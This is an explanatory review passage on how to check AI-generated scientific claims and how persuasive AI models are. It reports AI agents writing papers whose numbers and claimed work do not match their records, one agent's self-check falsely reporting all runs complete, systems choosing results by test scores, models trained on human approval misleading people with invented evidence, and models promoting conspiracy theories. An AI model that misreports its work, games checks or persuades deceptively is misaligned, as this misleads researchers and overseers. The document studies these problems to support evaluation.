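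An explanation can pass all these checks without being new, so novelty needs a separate check. A reader's impression is a poor way to judge whether an explanation is new.

In *All That Glitters is Not Novel*, Gupta and Pruthi (2025) asked 13 experts in natural language processing to presume that 50 AI-written research documents contained plagiarism and to look for the sources. Gupta and Pruthi generated 36 of the documents as new proposals, using Claude 3.5 Sonnet and the program from Si and colleagues' first study. Developers of AI research systems had published the other 14 to show what their systems could do. The experts gave a document a 5 if its method matched one or two earlier papers point by point, and a 4 if a significant part of the method came from two or three papers without credit.

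The researchers then emailed the earlier papers' authors, who confirmed a score of 4 or 5 for 12 documents (24%). Including cases where the authors could not be reached, the total was 18 (36%). The confirmed cases included 5 of the 14 published examples. One proposed a "resonance graph" for estimating a model's uncertainty, which was a 2023 paper's "weighted adjacency matrix" under a new name. The reviewers in Si and colleagues' study had missed this because they were rating novelty, not looking for a source.

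Automatic detectors did badly even on an easier test, mainly because they often failed to find the paper that had been copied. Gupta and Pruthi had GPT-4o disguise 480 published papers as new proposals. Models that were given a proposal and its source together recognised the copying about 89% of the time. When they had to find the source with an academic search engine, GPT-4o succeeded 68.5% of the time and Claude 3.5 Sonnet 51.3%. Turnitin, a commercial plagiarism detector, and OpenScholar, a system for searching papers, caught none of the 36 proposals they were tested on.

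The 24% figure may be too high or too low. Experts who expect plagiarism may overestimate it, and in four cases the original authors lowered a score by two points or more. But the experts also had limited time and may have missed some sources. The study had no human-written proposals for comparison, so it doesn't show that AI systems borrow more than people do.

A newer study, *Do AI Scientists Know What's New?* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), reports much better detection. Its checker, ClaimNov, splits a proposal into two or three claims and compares each with similar claims in earlier papers. ClaimNov rejected 367 of 380 disguised versions of published papers, and wrongly rejected only 1.5% of 400 AI-generated ideas that contained something researchers later published. Existing checkers that rejected more of the disguised papers also tended to reject more of these good ideas.

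However, ClaimNov searched at most 20 papers for each disguised proposal, and the source was always among them. The test therefore largely skipped finding the source among millions of papers, the step at which the earlier detectors had failed. ClaimNov may be more useful for judging each claim separately, since most good papers combine old parts with a new one.

A model's reasons can be convincing even when its conclusion is wrong. *Is this Idea Novel?* (2026) tested models on 1,381 ideas that experts had already judged. The models' reasons were much like the experts', but their conclusions about novelty often differed.

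### Errors in papers written by agents

Before weighing an experiment's result, readers need to know that the experiment happened as described. *Into the Unknown* (Lee, Kim and colleagues, 2026) gave nine AI agents 15 open research problems, mostly from scientists at US national laboratories. The agents could do all the work in code, had no time limit, and knew the rules in advance. They wrote 135 papers, and 114 failed an integrity check.

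| Problem | Papers affected |
|---|---|
| Paper does not match its code | 90 |
| Reported numbers contradict the records | 85 |
| Paper claims work that the agent never did | 68 |
| Agent used data reserved for the final test during development | 23 |

A paper failed if it broke any one rule, so the total makes the papers sound worse than they were. The results also varied greatly between agents. Of GPT-6 Astra's 15 papers, 11 passed the integrity check, while six of the nine agents had no papers that passed. But no paper met all the scientists' requirements.

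One mistake shows why an agent's report on its own work is weak evidence. Claude Fable 5 planned a set of experiments but left four of them out of the schedule. It then wrote a program to check that everything had run, but based the program on the same incomplete schedule. The program reported 41 out of 41 runs complete, even though the four omitted experiments had not run.

The judge in this study was also GPT-6 Astra. *Beyond fabrication* (Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues, 2026) regraded 30 of the papers with a model from another company, which passed twice as many as GPT-6 Astra had. The two judges ranked the companies' agents in the same order, so the comparison between agents is more reliable than the overall failure rate.

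Alfaqeeh and colleagues also traced 256 numbers from 18 papers by hand. About four in five of the unsupported numbers were in the agent's files but came from the wrong experiment, measure or run. A program that only looked for each number somewhere in the files would have accepted at least 87% of these. Their program also checks whether the surrounding text points to the right result. People agreed with its decision for 78 of the 85 numbers it certified. But it could certify only about a quarter of the numbers, and most of the rest were traceable too, so a failure to certify a number is not evidence that the number is false.

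Selective reporting can happen even when every number is accurate. In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) gave two automated research systems sets of five candidate results to choose from. At first, the candidate that did best in development also did best on the final test. They then reversed the test scores, so that the candidate that did worst in development did best on the test. The AI Scientist v2 went from never choosing that candidate to choosing it 49% of the time, and Agent Laboratory went from 1% to 10%. Choosing results by their final test scores makes a method look better than it is, because some of the high scores are due to luck.

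The same researchers tested for leaked data by changing 20% or 30% of the answers at random, so a method without leaked data should score no more than about 80% or 70%, respectively. Some runs of The AI Scientist v2 reported 100%. The researchers found that some runs had used only part of the data or made up an easier dataset, which the papers did not always mention. They found no sign that either system had trained on the test answers.

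Readers can rarely detect such problems from the paper alone. In Luo and colleagues' audit, which included some deliberately planted faults, a language model was right 51% of the time when it saw only the paper (guessing would give 50%) and 74% of the time with the code and logs. *Winning Reviews, Losing Discovery?* (2026) gives later figures of 53.7% and 81.5% for the audit. *ScientistOne* (2026) describes a paper whose program worked but used a completely different algorithm from the one in the text.

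Auditors also make mistakes. *Phantom Citations or Phantom Detectors?* (2026) corrects its own first version, which reported that 17% of the references in a set of survey papers were fabricated. The true figure was about 0.14%. The other references had appeared fabricated because of errors in how the audit extracted and classified them.

### A thousand theories and twenty experiments

AI systems can now produce papers cheaply. The system in Tang and colleagues' study produced 166 papers in 417 hours, at about $1,120 each, including the computing for experiments. Fifty-five volunteers then spent three weeks reviewing the papers, but 26 remained unreviewed. The reviewers reported integrity problems in 39 of the 140 papers they reviewed.

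Models can do some of this checking quickly. In Lee and colleagues' study, an agent took about 14 hours on average to produce a paper, and the judge took about 28 minutes to grade it. But the judge was examining existing records, whereas a new experiment on living cells can take weeks and a clinical trial can take years. AutoCog worked on a subject where experiments are unusually cheap, and its ten experiments cost about $200 in payments to participants.

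Suppose an AI system proposes 1,000 theories, of which 10 are true, and a laboratory can run 20 experiments. Assume each experiment tests one theory and gives the right answer. If the laboratory chooses theories at random, it will find 0.2 true ones on average, and about four times out of five it will find none.

The laboratory could instead rank the theories and test 20 chosen at random from the top group, or the whole group if it has fewer than 20. Every ranking in the table puts 8 of the 10 true theories in the top group, but the number of false theories in that group varies.

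| False theories in the top group | Size of the top group | True theories found on average |
|---|---|---|
| 40% of them | 404 | 0.4 |
| 10% of them | 107 | 1.5 |
| 1% of them | about 18 | 8 |

With a perfect ranking, the experiments would find all 10. The number of experiments is the same each time, so how many they find depends only on the quality of the ranking.

Generating more theories hardly helps. With 10,000 theories, 100 of them true, the middle ranking would produce a top group ten times as large with the same proportion of true theories, so the laboratory would still find 1.5 true ones. Doubling the budget to 40 experiments would raise this to 3. Adding a second ranking with the same error rates would help more, if its mistakes were independent of the first's. About 6 true theories and 10 false ones of the original 1,000 would pass both, few enough to test them all. Two model judges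 that give high scores to the same style of argument would not be independent, so it would be better to combine different kinds of check, such as checking units and comparing the theory with existing data.

Real experiments also sometimes give wrong results. If 5% of false theories pass by luck, a laboratory that chooses theories to test at random would get about five false successes for every true one. This is a good reason to replicate a success before building on it.

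### What a claim should supply

Before people believe an explanation from an AI, they should ask for:

- a precise statement of the explanation, including where it should hold and what result would refute it
- a prediction, recorded before the data came in, that differs from what the best rival explanation predicts
- the data, code and logs for every run, including the ones that failed
- a list of the accepted results it conflicts with
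- the closest earlier work, from a search by someone who was trying to find the idea elsewhere
- a replication by people who did not propose the explanation, under changed conditions if possible
- for any mathematical part, a formal statement that experts have read, with the axioms it uses and the verdicts of several independent checkers

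## How AI persuades people

Most people who get an explanation from an AI will read it, perhaps raise an objection, and make up their minds. Few will ask for replications or search for earlier versions of the idea. Researchers have measured how much such conversations change people's opinions, mostly on politics. In their experiments, recent models have changed opinions more than expert human debaters.

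### Measuring a change of mind

Suppose researchers want to measure how persuasively a model can argue for a lower voting age. They ask people to rate their agreement with the policy from 0 to 100, then randomly assign each person to either a conversation in which the model argues for the policy or a control conversation in which it discusses something unrelated, such as pets. Everyone then rates the policy again. If average agreement rises from 45 to 58 in the first group and from 45 to 46 in the control group, the persuasive effect is 12 percentage points.

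The researchers subtract the change in the control group because ratings can change for reasons other than the conversation. For example, people who gave an unusually extreme first answer tend to give a more moderate second one. Random assignment makes the two groups alike on average, so a difference between them that is too large to be due to chance must come from the conversation.

An average effect of 12 points could mean that everyone moved by 12 points, or that one person in five moved by 60 and the rest didn't move. The average also measures only agreement, and someone can agree with an argument without being able to explain it.

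### What makes a model more persuasive

The largest study of this kind, *The levers of political persuasion with conversational AI*, appeared in *Science* in December 2025. Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues recruited 76,977 adults in the UK to talk with one of 19 language models. The conversations covered 707 political issues, and those meant to persuade lasted nine minutes on average. A 200-word message from GPT-4o moved opinions by 6.1 points, and a conversation with the same model moved them by 2.9 points more.

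The researchers then measured how much each of several changes added.

| Change | Effect without it (points) | Added effect (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Ten times as much computing in the main training | 10.6 | 1.6 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, open models | 7.3 | 2.3 |
| Picking the most persuasive reply, commercial models | 9.8 | 0.6 |
| Telling the model to use facts and evidence | 8.3 | 2.3 |
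| Giving the model information about the person | 8.5 | 0.4 |

The figure for computing is a projection for models larger than those of the time. Further training could matter more than size. Two versions of GPT-4o, released seven months apart and apparently equal in size, differed by 3.5 points, more than the projected gain from a hundred times as much computing.

The researchers trained a second model on 56,283 conversations to predict how much a reply would change someone's mind. At each turn, the persuading model wrote at least 12 replies, and the second model chose the one it predicted would be most persuasive. This method made a small open model at least as persuasive as the older GPT-4o. Training models to imitate 9,000 successful conversations barely increased persuasiveness.

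The researchers also tried eight sets of instructions. Telling the model to use facts and evidence worked best. Human campaigners use moral reframing, which presents a policy in terms of the listener's own values, and deep canvassing, which relies on listening and sharing experiences. Both did worse than telling the model to be as persuasive as it could. They may still work well for human campaigners, since the experiment tested only how models used them. Personal information helped very little, although many people have worried about AI that tailors political messages to individuals.

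The most persuasive versions of the models were also less accurate. Overall, an automated fact-checker rated 81% of the models' claims as accurate. When the researchers told the newer GPT-4o to use facts and evidence, 62% of its claims were rated accurate, compared with 78% under other instructions. The most persuasive combinations of model, instructions and training had an effect of 15.9 points, compared with an average of 9.4 across all conditions, and 30% of their claims were inaccurate, compared with an average of 16%.

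The false claims may not have been what persuaded people. *How do AI models persuade?*, from the UK's AI Security Institute, which ran the study with several universities, suggests that a model that has to supply many facts may run out of reliable ones. Telling one model to make up information did not make it significantly more persuasive, but this was a weak test because the instruction raised the share of inaccurate claims by only 2.5 percentage points.

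### AI against debaters and canvassers

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four preregistered experiments comparing AI with skilled human persuaders, with 18,978 conversations and 6,923 people to persuade. In the first three, participants rated one of ten UK policy proposals and then exchanged text messages with either an AI or a person, without knowing which. The typical persuasive conversation lasted 14 minutes. The researchers instructed the AI models, which included Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, to use facts and evidence.

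The researchers recruited four groups of human persuaders. They picked 132 laypeople at random from a survey site, and ran a four-round tournament in which 1,154 others competed for 87 places in the experiment. The third group was 56 debaters who had all reached at least the semifinals of a major international competition, including four world champions. The debaters chose the policies and did an average of eight hours of paid research. The fourth group was 19 professional canvassers from a UK fundraising firm, who had typically held about 10,000 conversations in their careers. To encourage effort, the researchers gave £1,000 to the best persuader in every group except the random laypeople.

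| Human persuaders | Their effect (points) | AI's lead (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 (6.7 to 9.7) |
| Tournament winners | 7.2 | 5.6 (4.1 to 7.1) |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 (3.1 to 6.1) |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 (4.3 to 7.5) |

AI was more persuasive than people on all ten policies. Among participants who initially opposed the proposal, 48% supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24% to 34% after talking to a person, depending on the group.

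Even the most persuasive people don't seem to match the AI. In the first two experiments, the best individual had an estimated effect of 9.9 points, compared with an average of 13.9 for AI. The researchers adjusted each person's estimate towards their group's average because most people held few conversations. Without that adjustment, people beat the AI by a significant margin no more often than would be expected by chance.

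### Coaching the people and slowing the AI

Chess players have improved by studying programs that beat them, so Hackenburg and colleagues invited the debaters back to study the AI. Over two four-hour sessions, 43 debaters practised against it, read its instructions and reviewed their old conversations. They could see how much each conversation had changed the other person's mind, and what the AI would have written at any point.

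The debaters then wrote 19% more words per message and made 54% more factual claims. Their persuasive effect rose by only one point, which could easily have been chance. The gap between them and AI in the same experiment shrank from 6.0 points to 4.1.

Slowing the AI down and shortening its replies worked better. It had replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters had taken about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers held the AI's replies to similar lengths and delays in some conversations, its lead over the coached debaters disappeared (estimated difference 0.0 points, interval −1.7 to 1.6).

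This suggests that AI was ahead mainly because it could write more in the same time. The interface may have added to that advantage, since people couldn't paste in prepared text or type while waiting for a reply. Removing those restrictions might help a well-prepared debater, though a debater who pasted in 294 words would still have to find a passage that answered the last message.

### Does the number of claims explain the effect?

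Hackenburg and colleagues propose that the extra writing helps because it contains more information. They counted fact-checkable claims, true or false. The unrestricted AI made about 37 per conversation, and the restricted AI about 12.

They then compared 13 conditions, each a type of human persuader or a version of AI. A curve based only on the average number of claims accounted for 89% of the variation in persuasive effect. The curve flattens as claims increase, so going from 10 claims to 20 predicts the same gain as going from 20 to 40. Participants who talked to the restricted AI also rated it about 12 points lower on both the strength of its arguments and how much they had learned. Their ratings for feeling understood and for enjoyment were lower by about half as much.

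A fit this close does not prove that the claims caused the persuasion, because nobody randomly assigned the number of claims. The limit on the AI also changed its speed and the length of its messages, and made it seem more human. Persuaders who make many claims may also have other advantages, such as organising their arguments better. The fit was just as good among the human groups alone, but there were only four of them.

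One comparison fits the explanation poorly. The coached debaters made 1.6 more claims per conversation than before coaching, an increase of 54%, which implies a rise from about 3 claims to between 4 and 5. The restricted AI made 12 and was no more persuasive than the debaters. Either the debaters chose their claims better, or something other than claims helped them persuade people.

*Just the Facts* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2026) tested possible causes more directly by removing them one at a time. US adults described a conspiracy theory they believed, and a model then argued against it. In the standard version, belief fell by 10.9 points. When the researchers told the model to persuade without evidence or reasoned argument, it used stories, analogies and appeals to feeling, and belief fell by only 3.8 points.

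In another version, they told the model to keep its answers short. It wrote about half as many words and made about a third fewer claims (17.7 instead of 26.2), but belief fell by 13.8 points, slightly more than in the standard version. So the model needed facts and arguments to be highly persuasive, but it did about as well with fewer of them. The experiment could reliably detect only differences of about six or seven points or more, so it doesn't rule out a smaller benefit from extra claims. A better test would keep the length and speed of the messages the same and vary only the number of claims.

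Hackenburg and colleagues consider three reasons why making more claims might be more persuasive. Each claim might add a little weight, or a longer list might be more likely to include the one argument that a particular person finds convincing. People might also treat a large number of arguments as a sign of a strong case, without evaluating them. If so, the fact that people were convinced would be very weak evidence that the arguments were good.

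Some of their results suggest this. The number of accurate claims predicted the effect less well than the total number of claims did (R² of 0.75 versus 0.89). Whether participants thought their partner had made things up was almost unrelated to the share of the partner's claims that were false.

### From opinions to donations

Participants can move a slider without giving anything up, so the fourth experiment involved money. Participants received a £1 bonus and could give any part of it to Save the Children after talking to Claude Opus 4.6, a professional canvasser or an AI that discussed something unrelated. The 18 canvassers came from a firm that had raised £824,297 for the charity between 2016 and 2023. The researchers told Claude to give concrete facts about what a donation achieves.

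Compared with the unrelated conversation, Claude raised the average donation by 21.3 pence and the canvassers raised it by 6.6 pence. Claude persuaded more people to give, and those who gave donated more. The setting was unusual for the canvassers, who had to type, and participants were giving away a small sum they had just received.

The explanation based on claims may not apply as well to behaviour as it does to opinions. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (2026) reports that how much a conversation changed people's opinions did not predict how much it changed their behaviour. Telling a model to give information about the issue was among the best ways to change opinions but the least effective way to get people to act. Facts about what a donation achieves may affect people differently from facts about whether a policy is right.

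### How long the effect lasts

In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues had 2,782 people from their first three experiments rate the same policies again, five to ten months after their conversations. AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. The human persuaders' effect had fallen from 7.3 points to 0.4, which is too small to distinguish from zero. The researchers detected no lasting effect of either on donations after about four and a half months.

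In 2025 Hackenburg and colleagues reported that 36% to 42% of the effect of talking to GPT-4o remained after a month. Changes in other kinds of belief may last longer. Costello and colleagues note that in one of their earlier experiments, reductions in conspiracy beliefs were about as large after two months as they were at first.

A small effect that lasts for months is informative because it is hard to explain as politeness towards the researchers. But a single conversation evidently changes most people's views only slightly. Nobody knows whether repeated conversations would change them more.

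### Persuasion outside an experiment

The researchers in these studies paid volunteers to keep talking. Outside a study, many of the volunteers might have stopped reading after a minute. The conversations were also in writing and between strangers, so AI might not be more persuasive than someone the listener knows and trusts, or someone who talks to the listener in person.

Participants in the contest between AI and people also didn't know whether they were talking to a machine. The evidence on how much this matters is mixed. *Toward Meaningful Transparency for AI Chatbots* (2026) reports that a chatbot is less persuasive if it discloses that it is trying to persuade. In *Just the Facts*, telling people in advance that the AI would try to change their minds made no detectable difference.

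In *Where is all the AI persuasion?*, Tadepalli (2026) argues that there is no evidence of comparable persuasion outside the laboratory, although every campaign and intelligence agency can use these models. This is a reasonable objection to assuming that the results carry over, but weaker evidence that they don't, because a shift of a few points that mostly fades would be hard to notice without a control group. In *Current AIs out-persuade professionals in lab settings*, Linch (2026) also doubts that AI beats professionals outside the laboratory, and adds that people understand AI's ability to persuade much less well than its ability in mathematics.

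### Why an earlier review found no difference

*A meta-analysis of the persuasive power of large language models* (Hölbling, Maier and Feuerriegel, December 2025) found no clear difference in persuasiveness between AI and people. It combined 12 results from seven earlier studies with 17,422 participants. To compare studies that used different scales, it divided each difference between AI and people by how much individuals varied. The average was 0.02, with an interval from −0.05 to 0.09, where zero means AI and people were equally persuasive.

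The experiments in the review were quite different from the recent ones. Five of the 12 results came from GPT-3 or GPT-3.5, and the newest model was Claude Sonnet 3.7. In seven of the 12, people read a single message instead of having a conversation. Other studies of single messages also found that AI and people were about equally persuasive. *Comparing the persuasiveness of role-playing large language models and human experts* (2025), for example, found that messages from GPT-4 rivalled those of human persuasion experts.

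The experiment that slowed the AI suggests that the format matters because a model's speed helps it in a live conversation, where a person has to find facts and compose a reply while the other person waits. Someone writing a single message can spend hours on it, so the model's speed is no advantage there.

The review's analysis of what made AI more persuasive is less helpful, because it estimated the separate effects of five factors from only 12 results. It suggested that conversations were more persuasive than single messages, but it also implied that the GPT-3 models were more persuasive than the GPT-4 models, which is a reason to distrust it. Nobody has established how much of AI's recent lead comes from better models, how much from better instructions and how much from live conversation.

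### Scientific topics

Opinions on the policies in these experiments depend partly on values, and people had already heard arguments about many of the policies. Several other studies have tested AI persuasion on subjects where scholars broadly agree.

In *Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities*, DiGiuseppe and Robison (2026) recruited 2,144 Americans who disagreed with most academic economists on a question such as whether rent control works or whether tax cuts pay for themselves. ChatGPT argued for the economists' view over three rounds. Agreement with the mistaken view fell by 1.2 points on a scale from 0 to 4 (30 points out of 100). But the study had no comparison group that talked with ChatGPT about something unrelated. Some of the fall probably occurred because people selected for holding a view tend to give more moderate answers when asked again.

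Some participants first read a warning that ChatGPT was biased against their political party. The strongest warning reduced the change by 28%, and people who saw it argued back more. They were responding to the source, since the warning provided no evidence about rent control or taxes.

Results on climate change are less consistent. *Addressing climate change skepticism and inaction using human-AI dialogues* reports that conversations with AI substantially weakened people's specific doubts, while a message about the scientific consensus did not. About 35% to 40% of the effect remained after a month. In *The promise and limitations of using GenAI to reduce climate skepticism*, the effects on scepticism were small and did not last, and extending the conversation from three rounds to six did not increase them. The first study tailored the conversation to each person's main doubt, which may have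 helped.

In *Human–Generative AI Interactions and Their Effects on Beliefs About Health Issues*, 149 participants talked to ChatGPT about flu vaccination and climate change for course credit. Their misconceptions about the vaccine decreased, but those about climate change did not. The study only compared answers from before and after the conversations and had no control group.

In all these cases the AI defended a view that experts already held. It could draw on decades of published evidence, and a sceptical reader could look up what others had written. An AI with a new explanation of, say, dark matter would have far less to cite. It could still produce 37 claims in a conversation, but most would be about the background to the problem, and few would support the new explanation over its rivals.

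*Personalized to Persuade* (2026) comes closer to testing how people respond to an unfamiliar idea. It put 407 people in a fictional scenario that they had no opinions about, where an AI assistant argued against expert recommendations. A neutral assistant was more persuasive than one that was warm or tailored its answers to the person. So a plain style may work best for an unfamiliar subject, and readers could easily mistake it for impartiality.

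*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (2026) tested persuasion on questions of physics, logic and probability. Participants who knew more about a subject were no better at resisting the AI's arguments. Those who enjoyed thinking hard resisted somewhat better, by about four percentage points for each standard deviation in their score on a questionnaire. This is a reason not to assume that expertise protects people, but knowing some physics is very different from having spent years on the problem that a new theory addresses.

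None of these experiments asked researchers to judge an explanation that was new to their field. Researchers would normally do that by reading a paper, checking its references and discussing it with colleagues for weeks. Speed would help an AI much less under those conditions, because a human author has time to assemble just as much evidence. Speed would help more if scientists began to assess new theories by questioning a model directly, since the model could immediately answer every objection with more claims than anyone could check before replying.

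## Whether persuasion by AI favours true ideas

Suppose scientists propose 10,000 new theories, of which 100 are right, and an AI argues for all 10,000. The table shows what one listener could conclude about a theory that convinced them, and compares this with experiments that support a right theory 80% of the time and a false one 5% of the time.

| What the theory has passed | Right theories left | Wrong theories left | Chance that it is right |
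|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 100 | 9,900 | 1% |
| An AI that convinces 60% of listeners either way | 60 | 5,940 | 1% |
| An AI that convinces 60% if right, 30% if wrong | 60 | 2,970 | 2% |
| One experiment | 80 | 495 | 14% |
| Two independent experiments | 64 | about 25 | 72% |

As before, the ratio between the two success rates is what matters. It is 1 for the first AI, 2 for the second and 16 for a single experiment.

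The table treats listeners as either convinced or not, which is a fairly reasonable simplification. In *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing*, Moore, Goodman and colleagues (2026) asked people for their opinion after each message from GPT-5. About half barely changed their opinion. The rest changed theirs substantially early on, then went partly back.

Nobody has compared how often AI succeeds in arguing for true and false new scientific theories. On other subjects, researchers have found that AI is often about as successful when it argues for wrong answers as when it argues for right ones.

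### Right and wrong answers in a quiz

A quiz is a convenient test because the answers are known. In *When Large Language Models are More Persuasive Than Incentivized Humans, and Why* (2025), Liu, Salvi and colleagues gave people ten two-choice questions and paid them for correct answers. Some worked alone. Others chatted with either a person or Claude 3.5 Sonnet, who argued for the right answer on some randomly chosen questions and the wrong answer on the rest. The human persuaders earned money when they succeeded. A later experiment used DeepSeek v3 and a partly different set of questions.

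| Persuader | Accuracy alone | Persuader argued for the right answer | Persuader argued for the wrong answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Paid people | 70.2% | 78.0% (+7.8) | 62.4% (−7.8) |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 70.2% | 82.4% (+12.2) | 55.1% (−15.1) |
| DeepSeek v3 | 75.3% | 83.6% (+8.3) | 57.8% (−17.5) |

Claude was more persuasive than the paid people, whether it argued for right or wrong answers. DeepSeek was significantly more persuasive than they were only when it argued for wrong answers. The comparison with DeepSeek is weaker evidence because the people had taken part in the earlier experiment.

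If Claude argued for each side equally often, the accuracy figures imply that quiz takers were right about 65% of the time when they chose its answer and about 76% of the time when they rejected it. People who worked alone were right 70% of the time. Quiz takers who agreed with Claude were therefore slightly less likely to be right than people who worked alone, partly because the researchers made Claude argue for so many wrong answers, which an ordinary assistant would not do on purpose.

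People learned to resist Claude as the quiz went on. Its lead over the human persuaders was about 13 points on the first question and shrank by about a point with each further question. The decline came mainly from questions where Claude argued for the wrong answer. After quiz takers had stayed confident of the right answer while Claude argued against it, their compliance with Claude fell from 72.6% to 60.5%. But they could tell that Claude was wrong only because they already knew some of the answers. Someone reading about a new theory of dark matter can't check the AI this way unless they also ask it about physics they know well.

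Liu and colleagues also looked for features of the messages that might explain Claude's success. Claude wrote about five times as many words as the people did, and it more often used words expressing certainty, such as "completely" and "totally". When the researchers considered several features together, only the use of these certainty words still accounted for a significant part of Claude's advantage. The analysis only counted words, so it can't establish that sounding certain made Claude more persuasive. If it did, persuasiveness would be a bad way to choose between theories, because an AI can sound certain about any of them.

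### Arguing for and against conspiracy theories

Conspiracy theories are closer to scientific explanations, since they also propose a hidden cause for things people have seen. In the experiments described earlier, AI reduced belief in these theories by about 11 points on a 100-point scale, and in one case the reduction lasted for two months.

Those conversations could draw on decades of published rebuttals. *Reducing belief in conspiracy theories as they unfold using large language models* (Costello, Rabb and colleagues, 2026) tested the method within days of the 2024 attempt to assassinate Donald Trump and the 2025 assassination of Charlie Kirk. Discussing the conspiracy theories with the model lowered belief by about 7 points compared with discussing something else. After the attempt on Trump, when almost nothing was known about the gunman, the model relied less on facts and more on urging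 caution until more was known. The evidence on whether these effects lasted is mixed. Two months later, people who had discussed the attempt on Trump were less inclined to think that the truth about a second attempt would stay hidden. But the conversations about Kirk had no detectable effect on beliefs about a mass shooting a few weeks later.

In all these studies the model argued for the better-supported side, but Costello, Pelrine and colleagues (2026) tested both sides in *AI can effectively promote conspiracies unless it is truth constrained*. Participants named a conspiracy theory they were unsure about, and the researchers randomly assigned them to a model that argued for or against it. An automated fact-checker rated 91% of the theories false and 2% true. A version of GPT-4o with its safeguards removed lowered belief by 12.1 points when arguing against the theory and raised it by 13.6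 points when arguing for it. The ordinary version had similar effects, lowering belief by 12.9 points and raising it by 11.9.

Because the effects were so similar, the average change in belief is almost no help in judging which side was right. Participants' impressions of the AI were no better a guide, since they rated its arguments as stronger and said it gave them more new information when it promoted the theory.

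Very large changes were more informative. In the first experiment, 16% of the people who heard arguments against a theory moved at least 40 points towards the AI's side, compared with 7% of those who heard arguments in favour. The ratio, about 2.3, is slightly better than that of the second AI in the opening table. The researchers noticed this pattern after seeing the data, but it also appeared in their last experiment.

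Participants were also more careful about what they would say in public. In that last experiment, they wrote a social media post about the theory before and after the conversation. When the AI had argued against the theory, the proportion who would probably share a post supporting it fell by 24 percentage points. When the AI had promoted it, that proportion rose by at most 9 points, which could have been chance. Scientists also risk their reputations when they endorse a theory in print, so they might be similarly cautious, but we can't tell from this experiment.

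In the first experiment, straight after the conversation, a second model rebutted the false claims to people whose belief had risen, and their belief fell to about 6 points below where it had started. The rebuttal relied on a list of which claims were false, however, and nobody can supply such a list for an untested theory.

### Keeping an AI to the facts

The simplest way to make AI persuasion favour true ideas is to stop the AI from making false claims. Costello and colleagues told GPT-4o to use only accurate and truthful arguments. When it argued for conspiracy theories, this instruction cut the share of its checked claims that were clearly false from 22.8% to 5.9%, and its persuasive effect from 11.9 points to 4.6. Its persuasive effect when arguing against them stayed at about 11 points.

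Part of the difference came from the about 15% of conversations in which the model never really argued for the theory as it was told to, and often ended up arguing against it once it started listing accurate facts. This is encouraging because the instruction gave the better-supported side an advantage even though nobody had told the model which side that was.

Newer models differ widely in how far they will go without such an instruction. The researchers told four of them to promote conspiracy theories and allowed them to invent evidence.

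| Model | Tried to promote the theory | False claims | Change in belief (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 97% | 40.7% | +23.2 |
| Grok 4 | 94% | 82.1% | +20.9 |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 88% | 88.6% | +16.1 |
| GPT-5.2 | 21% | 3.6% | −14.0 |

GPT-5.2 mostly argued against the theories despite its instructions, so developers can build a capable model that resists this use. Among the other three models, the one that made the fewest false claims raised belief the most. Three models are too few to establish a pattern, but this result is consistent with the weak link between accuracy and persuasion in the conversations about policy.

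Accurate claims can still lead to a false conclusion. NASA did record over its original tapes of the first Moon landing, and the flag does ripple in the footage. Someone who hears only those two facts may well begin to wonder whether the landing was real. In the experiments with GPT-4o, even the quarter of conversations with the most accurate claims raised belief in the conspiracy theories, by about 5 points when the model had been told to be truthful and 11 when it had not. An AI could promote a scientific theory in the same way, by listing ten observations that fit it and omitting that they also fit its main rival. Checking each claim separately would not reveal the omission.

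Telling a model to be accurate also can't prevent mistakes it doesn't recognise. The facts about the Moon landing are settled and easy to look up, but nobody has yet checked the central claim of a new theory.

### Rewarding approval

Developers usually train language models partly on human approval, which can reward answers that only look right. People compare or rate answers, a second model learns to predict their judgments, and reinforcement learning trains the language model to give answers that the second model scores highly.

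The best-known evidence comes from Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*. They trained small models to answer questions about long passages and to write programs, then gave people three minutes to judge each answer or ten minutes to judge each program. Approval rose by 6 to 14 percentage points after training, but the output was barely more likely to be correct. In one version of the question task, people accepted 65.1% of the wrong answers, up from 41.0%. The trained models supported wrong answers with selective or invented evidence, and wrote faulty programs that passed the simple tests people usually tried.

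These numbers may not be reliable. Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF'*, reviewed the code and found major bugs that made the training unrealistic and unusually easy to exploit. When they fixed the bugs in one experiment, they found no evidence for the original claims. They still accept that training on human approval creates an incentive to mislead people, so the dispute is about how much this happens in practice.

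There is other evidence that people can approve of answers that are not true. *Do Large Language Models Get Caught in Hofstadter-Mobius Loops?* (2026) cites an analysis in which people tended to prefer answers that matched their existing beliefs, and training models on those preferences sometimes made them less truthful. It also notes that OpenAI withdrew an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 because the model had become excessively flattering. A model like that would probably tell a physicist that their own theory was promising even if it was bad.

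One alternative is to reward a model only when its answer is correct. This removes the reward for a convincing mistake, but it needs problems whose answers someone can check. It can also make the model's solutions harder to follow. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI trained a model on school mathematics and rewarded it only for right answers. Its accuracy rose, but its solutions grew longer and eventually became largely unintelligible. People who had 45 seconds to check each solution got worse at telling right ones from wrong ones.

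### Arguments that a weaker reader can check

Kirchner and colleagues then tried to train a model to write solutions that are both correct and easy to check. A large model, the prover, writes solutions, and a much smaller one, the verifier, judges them. In each round, the researchers train the verifier to recognise correct solutions, then train the prover in two roles. In the "helpful" role, the prover earns a reward for correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and in the "sneaky" role, for incorrect ones that the verifier accepts. The sneaky solutions go into the verifier's training for the next round, so it learns to spot the kinds of errors it used to accept.

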